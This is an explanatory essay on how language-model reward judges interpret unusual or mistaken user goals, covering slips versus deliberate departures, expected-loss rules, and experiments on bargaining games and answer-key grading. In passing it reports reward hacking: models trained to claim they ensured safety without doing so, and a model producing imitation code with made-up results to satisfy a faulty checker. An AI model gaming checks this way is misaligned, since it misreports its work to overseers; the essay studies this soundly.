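# When a reward signal should follow an unusual stated goal, and when it should fall back on sensible defaults

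## How a stated goal becomes a reward, and two ways to misread it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in some setting, receives a number called the reward in return, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, describes a robot that learns to walk from a reward proportional to its forward motion, and a chess program that gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

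The agent learns to maximise its reward, whatever the reward measures. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them but lose the game. A designer uses the reward to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", so the reward has to measure the right outcome.

Until recently that somebody either wrote a formula or labelled a large number of examples. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) pointed out that neither method suits an ordinary user. It is hard to write a formula for a "versatile" negotiator, and labelled examples cost too much to collect for each user's goal. They instead let the user describe the goal in plain words and had a language model, a program that has learned to read and write from huge amounts of text, do the scoring.

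Before training starts, the user writes the stated goal, either as a description or as a few examples of good and bad behaviour. The agent then plays one round of its task, and a small program turns what happened into text. A language model, called the judge, receives a description of the task, the stated goal and the text of the round, and is asked whether the behaviour satisfies the goal. Another small program converts the answer into a 1 or a 0, which is the reward signal. The agent updates on it and plays again. Since the user writes the goal only once, a judge that misreads it can repeat the error every round until the agent has learned the wrong goal.

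Developers now train language models themselves in much the same way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) covers methods in which a judge marks each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. It cites the technical reports for DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, two large Chinese models, as signs that companies now use such criteria in commercial training, though the companies document the practice only in part.

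A judge of this kind has to be able to change its standards on request. Older reward models could not, because they learned one set of preferences from a fixed collection of human choices, often including an accidental bias toward long answers. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that takes a written principle at the moment of use, so it can reward a customer service bot for brevity and a research assistant for detail. They also built a test from 50 principles and about 1,000 rankings of answers, and found that existing reward models adapted poorly to unfamiliar principles. But the team wrote every principle to be clear, specific and practicable, so a judge could get full marks on the test without being able to spot a typing error in a principle.

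### Why a goal can look odd

Suppose a woman trains an agent to negotiate her next salary. She wants a minimum of 60,000 but types 6,000. This is a slip, because the text differs from what she had in mind when she wrote it. Now suppose she asks for the highest salary on offer without mentioning hours, and the agent learns to accept a seventy-hour week. This is an omission. She cares about her hours, but it never occurred to her that the agent might accept longer ones in exchange for more pay.

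A job seeker might tell her agent to refuse every first offer because she has read that first offers are always low. This is an ill-considered goal, since she means it but would drop it at once if she knew that this employer withdraws an offer after any refusal. She might instead tell the agent to accept nothing above 20,000 because a higher salary would make her lose a disability benefit worth more than the extra pay. This is a deliberate departure, an unusual goal that she means and would stand by.

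The 6,000 and the 20,000 are both strangely low figures from a person who presumably likes money, so a judge that corrected strangely low figures would get one right and the other badly wrong. Asking "Did you really mean 6,000?" exposes the slip immediately. But if asked "Did you really mean to refuse every first offer?", she would honestly say yes and still lose the job. To catch an ill-considered goal like this one, somebody has to tell her about the consequence.

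Omissions are the most common of the four in rubrics, if Shan and Shao are right that criteria usually define what to evaluate but not how to evaluate it. An agent in training can exploit this gap. Shan and Shao describe models that learn to write that they have ensured safety, which matches the wording of a criterion, without doing the work to ensure it.

A judge can misread an unusual goal in two ways. If it takes the 20,000 ceiling for a mistake and rewards the agent for pushing the salary up, the woman gets her raise but loses her benefit. This is a wrong override, because she meant the unusual goal and the judge instead applied its default, which is what it would assume she wanted if the goal were missing or doubtful. The other error is a wrong compliance, in which the judge follows her words although she did not mean them, such as by rewarding the agent for accepting a job at 7,000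 because the stated minimum is 6,000.

A wrong override is harder for the user to diagnose than a wrong compliance, which she can trace to the missing zero in her own text. When the judge wrongly overrides her goal, she sees an agent that behaves sensibly but ignores her, and nothing in her text explains why. Unless the judge reports that it departed from the goal, she may conclude that the training failed and run it again.

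### Reading for sense

Listeners routinely correct for odd wording, mostly without noticing. The philosopher Paul Grice explained part of this skill with his Cooperative Principle: people in a conversation try to contribute what it needs at that point, and expect others to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives his example of a driver who mentions being low on petrol. A passer-by replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply doesn't say whether the station is open, but it would be useless if the station were shut, so the driver infers that the passer-by thinks it is open.

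A speaker can cancel an inference like this without contradicting anything already said, as when the passer-by adds "but I don't know whether it is open". A user with a strange goal can likewise cancel a judge's assumptions by writing, say, "accept nothing above 20,000, and yes, I mean above". Grice also distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a particular speaker means by it, and the two differ when the speaker makes a slip. He thought the speaker's meaning depended entirely on the speaker's intentions.

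A cooperative reading can favour an unusual goal. One of Grice's maxims is to give no more information than the conversation requires. People often have no need to write down a goal that everyone shares, so a written instruction is some evidence that its writer wants something else.

Philosophers of language have a related idea, the principle of charity. In W. V. O. Quine's version, if your translation has a foreigner asserting something startlingly false, the translation is more likely to be wrong than the speaker. Donald Davidson went further and treated charity as a condition for understanding anyone at all. Applied to goals, charity means reading the words so that they express a sensible aim, even against their literal meaning. What counts as sensible depends on the standard used. Lander University's philosophy pages distinguish a charity that tries to make the speaker's statements true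 from a "principle of humanity" that tries to make the speaker intelligible. Goals are not true or false, so the comparison is loose, but it bears directly on the woman with the benefit. A judge that looks for goals a person in her position could intelligibly have will keep her ceiling of 20,000, provided it knows or can guess about the benefit, while a judge that looks for goals it would itself endorse will strike the ceiling out.

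Psychologists have measured how readily people take an implausible sentence to mean something more sensible. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* cites several experiments in which participants read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about why. Some think people misparse the sentence, while others think they understand it correctly but make a mistake when answering a question about it.

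Language models can also misread an implausible sentence as a plausible one, and they do it more when they have a second task. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, on implausible sentences while they also did arithmetic. With the extra task, the models often answered as though the sentence had its plausible meaning, and the errors peaked when the arithmetic involved 30 digits. Newer models may well cope better. But a judge in a training run also does several things at once, because it has to read a goal and a long record of behaviour and compare them. It could wrongly override the goal by misreading it, before considering whether the user meant it.

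### Where default logic runs out

Computer scientists have their own theory of sensible assumptions. In 1978 the logician Raymond Reiter surveyed reasoning of the form "in the absence of any information to the contrary, assume...". His standard example is that birds fly, except penguins, ostriches, fledglings and so on. In ordinary logic, you cannot conclude that Tweety flies until you have proved that Tweety is not one of the exceptions, which you can't do if all you know is that Tweety is a bird. A default rule lets you conclude that Tweety flies unless you can deduce that Tweety is an exception.

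If you rely on defaults, you may have to take conclusions back. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* gives the example of a travel consultant who assumes that a client starts from Palo Alto, plans the whole trip, and then learns that the client starts from Los Angeles. The consultant must undo the first leg and possibly the last one, and can do so neatly only with a record of which parts of the plan depended on the assumption. *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) makes the general point that default conclusions are beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn.

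This seems at first to settle what to do with odd goals. "People want more money" is a default, and "Accept nothing above 20,000" is specific information to the contrary, so the judge sets the default aside and follows the goal as written.

The judge has learned only that the woman wrote that she wants at most 20,000. To conclude that she does want this, it must also assume that people mean what they write, except when they make a slip. That assumption is a default too, and the two defaults can block each other. Under one, the judge concludes that she meant her words unless something shows that she wants the ordinary thing, and under the other, it concludes that she wants the ordinary thing unless something shows that she meant her words. Reiter had already noticed that a pair of rules with this structure yields whichever conclusion is derived first, and he called theories that behave this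 way clearly unacceptable.

Breaking the tie by specificity would mean always following the user's words, even when they contain a typing error. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, proposed preferring the answer that rests on the most specific knowledge available, and a statement by this user about this negotiation is more specific than anything about people in general.

Reiter discusses checking an incoming fact before accepting it. If one toy block already rests on another, a program can reject a report that the lower block rests on the upper one, because two blocks cannot support each other. That check catches contradictions, but it would not flag a salary ceiling of 20,000, which is only rare. To handle rare goals, the judge needs information on how rare the goal is, how common the slip is, and how harmful it would be to mistake either for the other.

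### Follow, override or ask

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a decision rule for this kind of situation. It described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, open the calendar and fill in an appointment, or ask. Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of action and user goal, and the program used the estimated probability to choose the action with the highest expected value. This produced two probability thresholds, so that LookOut did nothing below the lower one, acted above the higher one, and asked in between.

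The thresholds depend on the stakes. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants one before opening it. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

When a user states an odd goal, let p be the probability that they meant it. Overriding the goal does harm only if they meant it, so the expected loss is p times the loss from a wrong override. Following it does harm only if they didn't mean it, so the expected loss is (1 − p) times the loss from a wrong compliance. Asking the user carries a fixed loss. The best option is the one with the smallest expected loss.

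With asking off the table, a little algebra gives the point at which following becomes better than overriding:

p > (loss from wrong compliance) ÷ (loss from wrong override + loss from wrong compliance)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50% and the judge should choose the more likely reading. Unequal losses move the threshold, so the judge should sometimes choose the less likely reading.

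The rule assigns no penalty to a correct guess and assumes that the answer to a question is always right, whereas Horvitz let the value of a question depend on whether the user wanted the service. It also weighs only a slip against a deliberate departure, so it doesn't handle the other two kinds of odd goal well. The woman who refuses every first offer means it, so p is close to 1, and the rule recommends following her goal even though doing so would turn out badly. With an omission, it isn't even clear what "following" the goal means, because the stated goal doesn't cover the whole situation.

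Psychologists of language have a standard way to estimate p. They treat speech and writing as a noisy channel, in which the sentence received may differ from the one the speaker intended. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* states the formula, Bayes' rule. The probability of an intended sentence, given the sentence received, is proportional to the probability that anyone would intend it, multiplied by the probability that it would come out as the sentence received. People seem to be good at estimating the second probability. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* used sentences such as "The gift for the children are under the bed", which several slips could have produced, and found that readers' corrections track how often speakers make each slip.

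### A worked example

Suppose a user trains a player for the Ultimatum Game, which Kwon and colleagues used to test unusual bargaining goals. Another player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the trained player accepts its share or refuses, in which case both get nothing. The user writes "reject any offer above 40%". Read literally, the instruction means that the player should accept low offers and reject high ones. Most people would guess that the user meant "below".

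The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that 0.5% of users want the odd rule and write it correctly 95% of the time, and that 1% of all other users write it by mistake. Out of 100,000 users, 500 want the rule and 475 of them write it. Of the other 99,500, 995 write it by mistake. The judge would therefore see the sentence 1,470 times, and the user would mean it in 475 of those cases, so p is about 32%.

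Suppose wrongly overriding the stated goal carries a loss of 10, because the user is a researcher whose whole study depends on the strange player, and wrongly following it carries a loss of 4, because an ordinary user soon notices the player refusing good money and has to retrain it. The expected loss is 0.68 × 4, or about 2.7, for following the stated goal and 0.32 × 10, or about 3.2, for overriding it. Following it is therefore better, even though it is about twice as likely to be a slip as not. If asking the user carries a loss of 1, asking is better than either.

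| Expected cost | Rule alone (p ≈ 32%) | Rule with a matching reason (p ≈ 98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the words | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Override them | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |

A judge that acts on the most probable reading would override here, which is the worst of the three options on these numbers. Such judges are common. Shan and Shao classify most methods that write a rubric for each task as producing a single best rubric without estimating its uncertainty, so these methods provide no value for p.

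The choice between following and overriding is sensitive to the slip rate, which a real judge can only estimate. If the rate is 2% instead of 1%, p falls to about 19%, and overriding now has a lower expected loss than following (1.9 versus 3.2). Asking is much less sensitive because, with these losses, it has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 10% and 75%.

Who is writing also matters. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) makes the probability of a message depend on who the partner is and what they know, so a listener resists a reading that this person would be unlikely to mean. Suppose the user works in a laboratory that studies bargaining, where 5% of people might want such a player. With the other numbers unchanged, p rises to about 83%, the expected loss from following the stated goal is about 0.7, and the question is no longer worth asking.

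*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to estimate probabilities close to these. In a small grid world, a person and a robot work together to reach one of four gems, and the person may say something like "Can you pass me the blue key?" GPT-3 estimated how likely a person with a given plan would be to say those words, and the method used Bayes' rule to combine that estimate with what the pair did next. Over 20 scenarios, its guesses about the goal had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human observers. But all four gems started out equally likely, so the experiment didn't test unusual goals. The method also used the person's own actions, whereas a judge in a training run sees only the agent's.

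The judge also sees the rest of what the user wrote, and a reason that fits the odd rule is strong evidence that the user means it. For example, a user might write, "Reject any offer above 40%. I want to see how people react when somebody turns down their generosity." Someone who wrote "above" but meant "below" would normally give a reason that fits the intended rule and clashes with the written one, such as "Reject any offer above 40%, because I won't be insulted with scraps." Suppose that only 1 in 10,000 users who don't want the odd rule would write it with a matching reason, and that all those who do want it can explain why. Out of 100,000 users, about 10 would then write it by accident and 475 would mean it. That makes p about 98%, so the judge should follow the words without asking.

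Repeating the rule is often weaker evidence of intent than giving a reason. If the user copies the sentence and pastes it lower down, the copy is identical whether the original was deliberate or a slip. The 475 users who mean it and the 995 who don't would all paste the same text, so p stays at 32%. Retyping the rule is stronger evidence, because a careless user would have to make the same slip twice. At 1% a time, the chance of that is one in 10,000, which makes retyping about as strong as the reason as evidence, but only if the two slips are independent. Someone who believes that the percentage refers to the other player's share will write "above" every time, and only the reason would reveal the misunderstanding.

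## A 2023 experiment: a language model rewards unusual bargaining goals

Kwon and colleagues tested a language-model judge, the GPT-3 version text-davinci-002, on bargaining games. The model is primitive by today's standards and had no special training for the job, unlike later judges trained to follow written principles. Several of the goals in the experiment were odd. One player had to turn down an even split of free money, and another had to come out of its deals with less than its partner.

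People want different things from a negotiator. In the paper's example, a working mother fighting for a livable wage may want a stubborn negotiator, while a new employee who hopes to get on well with the company may prefer a flexible one. The user therefore had to give GPT-3 the goal each time.

After each round, GPT-3 received a prompt with the user's goal and the outcome, and answered whether the outcome met the goal. A small program searched the reply and set the reward to 1 for "Yes" or 0 for "No". It skipped the round in the rare cases where it found neither.

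In most of the tests, the researchers also had an exact definition of the goal, which they kept out of the prompt and used for grading. Label accuracy is how often GPT-3's rewards agreed with that definition, and agent accuracy is how often the trained agent's behaviour agreed with it.

### Turning down good money

In the Ultimatum Game, a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer, since refusing leaves both players with nothing. Real people often refuse stingy offers to punish the proposer. Kwon and colleagues tested five rules for the responder: refuse anything below 30% of the money, below 60%, below $10, below $100, or anything other than exactly half. The 30% rule is ordinary human behaviour. The responder rejects an equal split under the 60% rule, and rejects 70% as too generous under the exact-half rule.

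The user conveyed the rule through examples of good and bad decisions. Given ten examples, GPT-3 labelled new offers about as well as a small neural network trained on the same ten. Given only one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate while the network got worse. When the researchers removed the explanation, GPT-3's label accuracy dropped by 31.67% on average, and the accuracy of the agents it trained by 28.8%.

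A sample prompt in the appendix shows the reason for the drop. The player refuses $0.22 out of $10, and the explanation is that $0.22 is less than $3. Without the explanation, the refusal fits a 30% rule, a 60% rule and almost any other rule, so the judge has to supply the threshold itself. A user's reason can also be evidence that they meant an odd rule, but the experiment didn't test that, because its explanations gave GPT-3 the rule.

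GPT-3 and the small network both scored perfectly on the exact-half rule, but a player that refused every offer would probably have done so too, because the researchers generated the offers at random and hardly any random offer is exactly half. Averaged over the goals in this game, GPT-3's labels were 91% accurate and its agents 90%, compared with 67% for both the network's labels and its agents.

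### Naming the goal

The next test used four textbook games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players chooses between two actions, which gives four possible outcomes with a payoff for each player. This time the user gave no examples and simply named a goal:

- total welfare, the largest sum of payoffs;
- equality, the same payoff for both;
- Rawlsian fairness, the best possible result for whoever gets less;
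- Pareto-optimality, an outcome where neither player can gain without the other losing.

These goals can conflict with self-interest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get the largest total when both cooperate, although each would gain by betraying the other.

For comparison, the researchers left the goal out and asked GPT-3 which options the players should choose. Naming the goal raised label accuracy by 48 percentage points on average. When the researchers scrambled the payoffs, so that familiar actions led to unfamiliar results, the gain was 36 points.

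GPT-3 had no useful default for a stated goal to override. Without a stated goal, it scored close to random guessing, and it often invented payoffs and reasoned incoherently. A model with a strong default for how people should play Chicken would have been a harder test, because the user's goal would have had to override it.

In this test, the scrambled games came closest to showing GPT-3 falling back on a default. The researchers suspected that GPT-3's training text contained these games many times, always with the payoffs in their usual places. In Chicken, the first option normally gives both players 2, but in one scrambled version it gives one player 3 and the other 1. A judge that relies on memory will then answer about the usual game instead of the one in the prompt.

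GPT-3 also got one of the goals partly wrong. It defined welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality correctly, but described Rawlsian fairness as the minimum a player could get if the other player maximised their own reward. Agents trained for Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality reached 75% accuracy, and those trained for welfare and equality reached 100%. The agents' task in these games was easier than GPT-3's, because an agent needed to find only one correct outcome, while GPT-3 had to avoid naming any wrong one.

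### The push-over

DealOrNoDeal is a longer negotiation, with up to 100 steps. Two players, Alice and Bob, divide some books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items and can earn up to 10 points, but both get nothing if they fail to agree. The researchers trained Alice to negotiate in four styles against a fixed Bob. A versatile Alice never repeats a proposal, a stubborn one keeps making the same one, a competitive one ends with more points than Bob, and a push-over ends with fewer.

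The push-over is the clearest unusual goal in the study, since the original game rewards Alice for her own points and most people would assume that a negotiator wants more of them. The prompt gave GPT-3 three sample negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short reason, but no definition of the style. The push-over it trained finished an average of 2.95 points behind Bob, while the competitive Alice finished 2.92 points ahead, so GPT-3 could evidently reward an agent for losing about as effectively as for winning. The push-over also reached a deal in every negotiation, compared with 88% for the competitive style.

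Across the four styles, GPT-3's labels were 90% accurate. Agents trained on those labels were 80% accurate, close to the 84% for agents trained on the exact definitions. The explanations in the prompt mattered again. For the stubborn style, label accuracy was 97% with the original prompt, 93% with new sample negotiations, and 79% with new explanations. It was 91% when the researchers replaced "stubborn" with synonyms, including the obscure "froward".

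The versatile style shows that label accuracy can be misleading. The small neural network labelled this style about as accurately as GPT-3 did, but it did so by answering "no" 96% of the time, when "no" was right 70% of the time. An agent that gets a reward of 0 for nearly everything can't learn which behaviour is better, and the agents trained on the network's labels did much worse than those trained on GPT-3's.

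### Ten users and a reversed sign

Kwon and colleagues then ran a pilot with ten people whose goals the researchers had not defined in advance. Each person chose a negotiating style or made one up. Four wanted a style like polite, considerate or push-over, four wanted one like stubborn or ambitious, and two wanted a versatile style. Each person picked three sample negotiations, marked whether Alice showed their chosen style in each, and explained why.

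The researchers trained one agent on these answers and a second on the same answers with every "yes" and "no" swapped. The users then rated both agents on ten new negotiations, using a scale from 1 (least aligned with their chosen style) to 5 (most aligned). The first agent averaged 3.72 and the second 1.56.

The researchers included the second agent as a contrast, but it also shows what happens when a judge follows a reversed goal. If a user had misunderstood the form and swapped "yes" and "no", GPT-3 would have rewarded the opposite of what they wanted. They would have received an agent like the one that scored 1.56, not far above the lowest possible mark. Nothing in the method would have prevented this wrong compliance.

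The prompt may have contained a sign that the label was a mistake. A user who wanted a stubborn agent might have written "Yes, because she kept repeating her proposal". If the researchers changed only the label, the prompt would read "No, because she kept repeating her proposal". Such a mismatch between label and reason is a typical sign of a mistake, but the low ratings suggest that GPT-3 mostly followed the label anyway.

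No prompt in the study contained a real mistake. The researchers reversed the labels on purpose, and everywhere else the written goal matched the intended one, so a judge that never questioned the written goal would not have been marked down. GPT-3 may have rewarded the push-over because it took into account that some people want one, or because it would have rewarded whatever the examples pointed to. Testing which explanation is right would require the same odd goal from two users, one who meant it and one who wrote it by mistake, with some other detail in the prompt that reveals the mistake.

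### Why the agent does not split the difference

The rule for when to follow or override a goal treats the choice as a single decision, but a reward judge makes that choice in every round, and the agent learns from the total reward.

Suppose the default is the exact opposite of the stated goal, as when a user writes "above" and most people would mean "below". Let r be the reward that the agent's behaviour deserves under the stated goal, either 1 or 0. Under the default, the same behaviour deserves 1 − r. If the judge applies the stated goal with probability q in each round, and the default otherwise, then

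expected reward = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − r) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1) × r

With q at 60%, behaviour that fits the stated goal earns 0.6 on average and behaviour that fits the default earns 0.4. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore follow the stated goal every time, not just 60% of the time. With q at 40%, it will follow the default every time. At exactly 50%, both earn the same, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer either.

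A judge therefore can't use the reward to hedge. If it assigns a 60% probability to the user having meant the odd rule, and applies that rule in 60% of rounds, the agent still learns to follow the rule as consistently as if the judge had been certain. Graded rewards don't help in a one-round game like the Ultimatum Game. Kwon and colleagues planned to explore using the likelihood of GPT-3's words as a reward between 0 and 1, but an agent that gets 0.6 for refusing and 0.4 for accepting will still always refuse.

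The formula is a special case of one in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. If f is the chance that the judge rewards behaviour it should not, and m is the chance that it fails to reward behaviour it should, the expected reward is f + (1 − f − m) × r. Setting both f and m to 1 − q gives the equation above. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how such errors affect training. In its model, the unwanted behaviour dies out if 1 − f − m is positive, and errors only slow this down. If 1 − f − m is negative, the unwanted behaviour takes over completely. The paper also tested this by corrupting the rewards of a small language model learning to write Python, and the model's accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign, as predicted.

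Real training matches the formula only roughly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of a model's mathematics questions. The model's score on a standard test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, much as the formula predicts. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Short training runs and penalties that keep an agent close to its starting behaviour can also leave it partway between the two readings.

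### A judge that is right 70% of the time

So far the judge has chosen its interpretation of the goal at random in each round. A judge that misreads a goal is more likely to do so in the same way every time, and most of its labels can still be correct.

Suppose that offers in the Ultimatum Game are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the user wants the agent to refuse anything below 60%. The judge treats refusing an even split as implausible and applies a default of 30% instead. Under both rules, the agent should refuse offers below 30% and accept offers above 60%, so 70% of the judge's labels are correct. But the judge mislabels every offer between 30% and 60%, the only range where the user's unusual goal makes a difference, and the agent will learn to accept all of them.

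The table compares this judge with three others. The figures follow from the formula, assuming the agent trains long enough to find the best response to each offer.

| Judge | Correct labels | Agent's correct decisions, all offers | Agent's correct decisions, offers of 30–60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error in 30% of rounds | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses the default in a random 40% of rounds | 88% | 100% | 100% |
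| Uses the default in a random 60% of rounds | 82% | 70% | 0% |
| Always uses the default | 70% | 70% | 0% |

Two judges that each get 70% of labels right produce completely different agents. The small difference in labels between the 88% judge and the 82% judge determines whether the user gets the goal they asked for or the one they were trying to avoid. Someone who checks a judge by counting its correct labels could easily miss these effects.

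The set-up in Kwon and colleagues' study made GPT-3's errors repeat. The user wrote the prompt once, and the researchers set GPT-3 to choose its most probable answer. In the Ultimatum Game, they saved its answers to 50 offers and used them as the reward for 10,000 training rounds, so the agents trained on each answer about 200 times on average, whether it was right or wrong. This may be why the agents lost almost as much accuracy as the labels did when the explanation was missing. If GPT-3's errors had varied at random from round to round, the agents could have learned to be more accurate than GPT-3.

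Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the effects of random and consistent checker errors. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, and added faults to an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in one common format also mostly delayed it, since the model could switch to another format. Consistently approving wrong answers did much more harm. One checker approved any answer that contained the word "python", and the model learned to write imitation code with made-up results. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's review. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict how badly training would go.

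A player in the Ultimatum Game can only accept or refuse an offer, so whenever the judge wrongly punishes refusing 45%, it also wrongly rewards accepting 45%.

### From a doubt to a rule

An agent can take a misreading further than the judge that rewards it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They did 814 training runs with various judges. An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the judge would accept the answer more than half the time.

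In one set of runs, the judge accepted only answers that it considered more than 98% likely to be right. It rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 12 of these correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. On new questions about former capitals, the trained model refused to name 98% of those it had known before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it hadn't forgotten most of them.

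Yue and Vance found the same pattern with four judges. At this level of strictness, the judges accepted between 13% and 45% of correct answers about former states, and between 54% and 92% of those about present-day ones. The Llama models then refused to name 89–98% of the former capitals they had known and only 1–6% of the present-day ones. This looks like the formula's majority rule applied to whole categories, since the judges accepted less than half of the correct answers in one category and more than half in the other. The other model, from the Qwen family, refused to name 53–82% of the former capitals.

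The majority rule doesn't explain everything. Llama also refused most of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. When Yue and Vance set the twelve verdicts by hand, four rejections were enough to raise the model's refusal rate for the category from 31% to 85%. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges shared the same doubt and rejected ten or eleven of the twelve.

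These runs involved facts instead of stated goals, so applying them to bargaining takes some guesswork. But a judge that followed the 60% rule except when the player refused an even split could plausibly train the player to accept offers of 45% and 55% too.

### Unusual goals after 2023

More recent work has tried stranger goals, and the researchers again meant all of them. *RF-Agent* (2026) used a language model to write the reward as computer code. The researchers worried that the model might have memorised the usual reward formulas for simulated robots, so they invented two tasks for a four-legged robot called Ant. One was to lie on its back with its feet pointing at the sky, as quickly and stably as possible, and the other was to run to a checkpoint and come back. They report that the approach works on both tasks and that their version of it beats earlier ones. Most people would call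 landing on its back a fall, so a judge that relied on defaults would have punished it. Code has an advantage over a yes-or-no judge, because someone who can read it can check before training whether it rewards lying down or standing up.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also tested reversed preferences, more systematically. It gave a reward model example preferences, reversed a share of them ranging from none to all, and measured whether the model followed the reversed preference in the same proportion of new cases. Matching that proportion is sensible for a reward model, but an agent that learns from such a model may still end up following the majority preference in every case.

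Xiong and Tambe (2026), in *VORTEX*, changed the two features of the 2023 method that make a misreading so harmful. Their system helps organisations allocate scarce resources, such as a health programme's phone calls to pregnant women. A manager might ask it to give slightly more priority to older patients. The language model turns the request into an extra reward, which the system adds to the programme's existing objective instead of replacing it. The system also compares each round's results with those of the previous round and revises the prompt, which was fixed in the 2023 method.

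Keeping the old objective limits the damage from a mistake, but it also hinders users who want to depart from that objective. If Alice earns 1 for each of her own points in DealOrNoDeal, plus a bonus of 1 for finishing behind Bob, she will never give up more than one point to earn the bonus. In most negotiations, a user who asked for a pushover will therefore get an ordinary hard bargainer.

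## Judges that mark against the answer key they were given

GPT-3 had no strong default to overcome in the bargaining games, but newer models have learned the answers to many exam questions. If one of them has to grade with an answer key that contains a wrong answer, the stated goal of following the key conflicts with its default of relying on the answer it learned.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave keys of this sort to thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. One question was how many campuses the University of California has, and the researchers replaced the true answer, 10, with 126. They then had a model write out one answer giving 10 and another giving 126, and each judge marked both answers against both keys. A judge that follows its key should accept 10 and reject 126 under the original key, and do the reverse under the swapped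 one.

Each question therefore has four pairings of key and answer. A judge's accuracy with a key is how often it marks the two answers according to that key. Comparing 126 with 126 is no harder than comparing 10 with 10, so a judge that follows the key should score about the same with either one.

The questions came from four existing sets: NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (largely "who" questions), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). The researchers took about 1,000 questions from each of the first three and 452 from FreshQA. They used a common marking prompt from OpenAI, which has the judge reply with a single letter for correct, incorrect or not attempted.

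The table gives results for SciQ, where the swapped key was another answer picked at random from the same set.

| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, swapped key | Accepts the swapped key's answer | Accepts the true answer despite the swapped key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 15% | 16% |
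| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94% | 25% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 93% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99% | 8% |

GPT-4o scored near 50% because it usually rejected both the true answer and the one that matched the key, not because it was guessing. It behaved as though an answer had to be true and also match the key, which is impossible when the key is false. An agent trained on these verdicts would learn little.

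Llama-3.3-70B more clearly overrode the key when it should have followed it. It accepted the true answer about twice as often as the one in the key, so an agent trained on its verdicts would tend to learn to ignore the key. The small reasoning version of Qwen accepted most of the true answers and most of the answers in the key.

GPT-5, the newest of the thirteen judges, mostly marked as the key required, losing at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Developers have released much stronger models since. Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of current judges, but their results are better evidence about the judges people used in 2024 and 2025.

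### What makes a judge ignore its key

The judges ignored absurd keys more than plausible ones. Besides the random swaps, the researchers asked GPT-5 for mistakes a person might make, such as saying that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. Every judge lost more accuracy to random swaps than to plausible ones, on every question set. On SciQ, Llama-3.3-70B lost 59.8 points to random swaps and 13.2 to plausible ones. A reader who suspected an error in the key would behave similarly, since a stranger key is more likely to be an accident.

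Most judges had their largest losses on SciQ and their smallest on PopQA. Lee and colleagues suggest that science facts are precise and stable, so models learn them firmly. How the researchers swapped answers may also have contributed. They matched answers by type, such as person, place or date, with one leftover category for everything else. On PopQA this usually replaced one person with another. Many SciQ answers are ordinary nouns like "volcanoes", which fall into the leftover category, where a random swap could produce nonsense.

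The judges also marked against the key more often when it wrongly named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it wrongly named an obscure one. They did so more often on questions about facts that never change than on questions about facts that change quickly.

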